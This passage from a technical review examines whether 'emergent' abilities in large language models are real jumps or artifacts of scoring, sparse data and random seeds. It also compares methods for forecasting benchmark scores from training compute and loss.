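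An engineer might get some warning by measuring the two rules separately. Let d be the accuracy on questions where the rules disagree, as in the original task, and a the accuracy on questions where they agree. Under the same assumptions as before, a = ½ + ½(p + q), so p = a − d and q = a + d − 1. If PaLM's 62-billion-parameter model had scored 90 percent on the questions where the rules agree, q would be about 0.35, and its score of 44.8 percent would hide real progress. If it had scored 55 percent, q would be about zero. Wei and colleagues caution that the real task and the distractor may interact, which would make these estimates inaccurate. The method also requires someone to have identified the wrong rule first.

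## Abrupt capability jumps and the prediction of task scores

On some tasks, small models and models ten times as large do no better than guessing, but even larger models do well. An engineer who has tested only the small ones has no trend to extrapolate. Researchers usually call abilities that appear this way emergent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it.

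Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found two claims in this definition: that the score rises steeply (sharpness), and that nobody can tell beforehand at what scale it will rise (unpredictability). Unpredictability is the real problem for someone planning a model, and either property can occur without the other. Water boils quite suddenly, but a cook with a thermometer knows when to expect it, while a share price can drift without any jumps and still be impossible to forecast.

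The word "emergence" also has an older meaning in complexity science. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that it refers to a system having a simpler, higher-level description, as a fluid does, and does not require an abrupt change.

### Jumps on few-shot tasks

Most of the evidence from 2022 comes from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model gets no further training. Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of models and listed the scale at which each ability first appeared:

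| Task | Family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
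| Comparing a word's meaning in two contexts | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last task shows that a flat stretch can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had the same general kind of architecture, beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute.

These thresholds also depend on how a model is designed and trained. GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored near chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. A PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters scored above chance on all 14.

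The curves contain very few points, however. On three-digit addition, Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for 13 billion and 80 percent for 175 billion. There is no model between 13 and 175 billion, so these scores don't show whether performance jumped suddenly or climbed steadily.

### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long and the score is exact match, which gives credit only if all ten are right. Let the loss per token fall as a power of the number of parameters N,

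ℓ = (N/c)^(−a).

The probability of getting one token right is p = e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, the probability of getting all ten right is p¹⁰. Here is an example with a = 0.5 and a loss of 2 nats at 100 million parameters:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy, p | Wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match, p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.000 | 14% | 8.6 | 0.0000002% |
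| 1 billion | 0.632 | 53% | 4.7 | 0.2% |
| 10 billion | 0.200 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 0.063 | 94% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 1 trillion | 0.020 | 98% | 0.2 | 82% |

The billion-parameter model gets about half the tokens right, but on a test of 100 questions it has an 84 percent chance of scoring zero. It would then look no more capable than the model a tenth its size. On 5,000 questions it would get about nine right, so a longer test would show some of the progress.

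In this example, the exact-match score of each model from 10 billion parameters up equals the per-token accuracy of a model one-hundredth the size. Requiring ten correct tokens instead of one therefore shifts the whole curve to models 100 times as large without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. An engineer who had measured per-token accuracy on the small models could have forecast the sharp jump in exact match.

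The same arithmetic makes the rise in addition scores look much less dramatic. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent would correspond to about 32, 53 and 95 percent of digits being right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were long. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

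They found the same with LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks. An answer counts as right if the correct option has the highest probability, so the score can stay flat while that probability rises. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities. They also produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed and restored pictures with steadily falling error, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when a picture counted as restored only if its error was below a cutoff.

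More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified on BIG-Bench appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common those measures are across BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the measure produced some of the reported jumps, but they don't claim that real jumps never happen.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they argued that this didn't explain the jump or predict the scale at which it would occur.

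### Are the jumps only in the measure?

One reply is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a binary measure but improves continuously on a finer one. The answer doesn't matter much for planning. Either way, engineers can extrapolate the finer measure, but they still have to convert the result into the score that users need.

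Another reply is that some jumps remain under smoother measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models at different points in training on MMLU and a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all started to improve only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. They therefore propose defining an emergent ability by loss instead of size, as an ability that models have only when their loss is low enough. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes from this that the dispute is also about what a measure shows about mastery of the task, not just whether the measure is continuous.

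These results refute the claim that a continuous measure always removes the jump. They don't contradict the LaMDA results, because the tasks and models were different.

Some tasks are impossible for a small enough model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the problem's difficulty. This is a real threshold, and its cause is known. But a network with too few layers might still earn partial credit, so some measures of performance might not jump at that threshold.

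### The same size, different seeds

Scaling plots usually show one training run per size, which hides another possible cause of jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

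At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded rose mostly gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The first highly successful runs appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

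Suppose the chance of success is 20, 50 and 80 percent at three increasing model sizes, and an engineer trains one model of each size. The chance that only the largest model succeeds is 32 percent, and so is the chance that only the smallest fails. Both results would look like a threshold, but at different sizes. The chance that a model fails after a smaller one succeeds is 20 percent, and that result could be mistaken for inverse scaling.

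Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring caused the clusters by replacing it with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two clusters remained.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers simulated it with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters. They randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, with 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the data, some runs scored near zero on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the right format. The others scored at least 25 percent, the chance level. The loss on the answers also formed clusters, but the general training loss varied smoothly around a single value. With 1.5 billion parameters and the same mixture, every run scored around chance or better.

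This helps explain how loss can be so predictable when some abilities aren't. However, the model in the Qwen experiment was largely learning an answer format, and it is unknown whether full training runs of much larger models vary as much.

### Learning where to look

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size and checkpoints saved throughout training.

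In one task, the prompt gives a sequence of numbers, then repeats most of it, and the model has to give the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted training run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints, so the jump also appears on a continuous measure.

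The jump coincided with attention becoming sparse. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and attention is sparse when nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterward, one head put its weight on the previous token and another on the token to copy.

To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took them from the first checkpoint that answered correctly and inserted them into the previous checkpoint, which had answered incorrectly, leaving the rest of that model unchanged. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the gain. They got similar results on two other tasks, completing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to.

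An intervention like this is much better evidence of a cause than two changes happening at the same time. But it brought the ability forward by only one checkpoint, at most 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The researchers also chose the 16 heads because replacing them helped most on that same prompt. The models were small and the abilities elementary, so the result may not apply to harder ones, such as writing a working program.

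Artificial tasks gave clearer results because the right pattern was known. In one, the input was 16 random bits, and each output bit depended on whether three of them contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in steps, and in the step examined, two attention heads jointly learned which inputs determined one output bit. Biasing the attention toward the right inputs let the network learn the whole task almost at once. In another task, networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps when the input was long enough, but learned immediately with the same kind of bias, so the hard part was learning which inputs to attend to.

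More attention heads made learning faster, perhaps because each head searches separately. This might be why larger models acquire such abilities sooner. The results also fit the quantization model, in which a smooth average loss is the sum of many abrupt steps.

### From compute to a score

There are two main ways to forecast a task score. In the two-step method, engineers predict the loss from compute and then predict the score from the loss, often with an S-shaped curve such as

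score = b + g/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing, g is the largest possible gain, L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the gain is half of g, and k sets the steepness. The direct method fits a curve to score against compute, without using the loss.

With b = 0.25, g = 0.6, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.0, an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss near the midpoint changes the predicted score by 3 points, and an error of 0.1 nats in L₀ changes it by 14. Small models provide very little information about L₀. At a loss of 2.5, the score is only 0.4 points above chance, while the standard error on a test of 1,000 questions is 1.4 points. Predicting the score therefore requires an estimate of where the steep part begins as well as a good loss forecast.

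OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding ability without using the loss. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and extrapolated from models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average followed a smooth trend, although larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this method requires problems that the small models solve at least occasionally.

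Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tested a similar law on twelve benchmarks:

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted for each benchmark. The ten-token example above has the same form, since −ln p¹⁰ is ten times a power law. If a model scores 10 percent and one with ten times the compute scores 20, the law predicts 32 percent after another tenfold increase and 46 after one more.

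Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, the predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a science test to 5.6 on grade-school mathematics. In a comparison of the two methods, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors that accumulate over the two steps.

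This is a good result over a fairly short extrapolation. They also fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and found it reliable only above an amount of compute that differed between tasks. The law describes how an ability grows after it appears, but can't forecast when it will appear.

### Most tasks in one study had no clean law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from the study of overtrained models by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved along a smooth curve that one could extrapolate from the loss. Scores on the other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were noisy.

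This looks much worse than the Apple results, but the two studies addressed different questions. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and dropped low scores from their fits. Many of the 46 tasks may have been too hard for the models tested. The range of models can also create or hide a trend. Scores on a yes-or-no reading test showed no apparent trend in one set of runs, but they did in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

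Some differences had less obvious causes. Scores on a commonsense test followed a clean curve in one project and changed direction in another, although both used established datasets. The projects differed in architecture, question format and the number of answer choices.

The text used to measure loss also affects how loss relates to task scores. When Lourie and colleagues used web text, models trained on two different datasets lay on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of completing descriptions of everyday situations. When they used computer code, models trained on one dataset looked clearly better than models with the same loss trained on the other. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found a close match between loss and ability across sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, provided the training data stayed the same.

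An average loss also discards information, since a model that is good at code and poor at prose can have the same average as one with the opposite strengths. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to predict the rest of a model's scores from the first 20 percent of its training run. The network used the earlier scores and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves used the true future loss.

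Part of that advantage comes from access to the earlier scores. Comparing three versions of the network isolates the effect of the token probabilities. On HellaSwag, the error was 0.5 points with individual token probabilities, 0.9 with no loss information and 1.8 with only the average probability. On eight of ten benchmarks, predictions were worse with the average than with no loss information. This suggests that average loss is a poor variable for predicting scores on particular tasks. The method needs a run already under way, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than for planning one.

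### Forecasting across the threshold

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, derived better variables from the benchmark scores themselves. They collected eight scores for each of 77 base models from 21 families. One combination of the scores, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance between models, and three combinations together accounted for about 97 percent. Within each family, general ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, but the same compute produced more ability in some families than in others.

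They then used these three numbers to predict scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted S-shaped curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. These are the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Task | Predicting from training compute | Predicting from three ability measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
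| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The fitted curves also show how abrupt the jumps were. On subtraction, the score climbs from 10 to 90 percent as compute grows about sixfold, measured in the compute the Llama 2 family would need. On unscrambling words, the same climb takes about a 160-fold increase. In a family whose models are a factor of ten apart in compute, the subtraction score would seem to leap suddenly, although the curve is continuous.

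Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up. The formulas take a model's scores on other benchmarks as input, so they can predict how a finished model will do on a new test. But to plan a model that doesn't exist yet, an engineer first has to predict those scores from compute.

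For the Delphi suite, Marin first used compute to predict continuous measures, such as the log-probability of the right option. It then converted these to scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the mathematics problems in GSM8K, using S-shaped curves fitted to models from outside the suite. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, Delphi's scores stayed near chance while the probabilities improved smoothly. The largest runs used to forecast the loss had 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so their scores would have shown almost no trend for a direct law to fit. The two-step method may be less accurate than a direct law where both work, but it can also be used when the available scores are near chance.

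It can do this because other people's models had already crossed the threshold. If no existing model could do a task, there would be no data for the second curve.

### What kind of failure is it?

A forecast can miss a jump for four reasons, and an engineer can test for each of them:

| Possible cause | How to check | What a better map could do |
|---|---|---|
| The score hides gradual progress | Rescore the same outputs with a graded measure | Forecast the graded measure, then convert it |
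| The curve has the wrong form | Train models on both sides of the bend | Describe the bend once some models have passed it |
| There is too little data near the threshold | Add test questions and intermediate sizes | Locate the threshold more precisely |
| The result depends on chance | Repeat the run with other seeds | Forecast the probability of success |

The jumps in arithmetic ability reported in 2022 seem to come mostly from the choice of score and from sparse data. The models' accuracy on individual digits was improving all along, and the published curves had wide gaps between model sizes. These were failures of particular maps, and better measurement largely fixed them.

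The MMLU results are harder to explain away because a continuous measure also stayed flat at first. If no measure improves before the bend, a fit to the smaller models can't predict where it will occur. An engineer can look for a measure that does improve, but may not find one.

Chance limits prediction in a different way. A seed has no consistent meaning across model sizes, so its success in a small model doesn't help predict its success in a large one. Near the threshold, even the best possible map from size and data can give only the probability that a run succeeds, and a company that trains one large model sees only one outcome. Farther above the threshold, chance hardly matters because nearly every run succeeds.

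A theory could help most with abilities that no model has yet. The proof about the retrieval problem gives the number of layers a transformer needs to solve it, without anyone first having to train one that succeeds. Nobody has derived a similar threshold for arithmetic, programming or exam questions.
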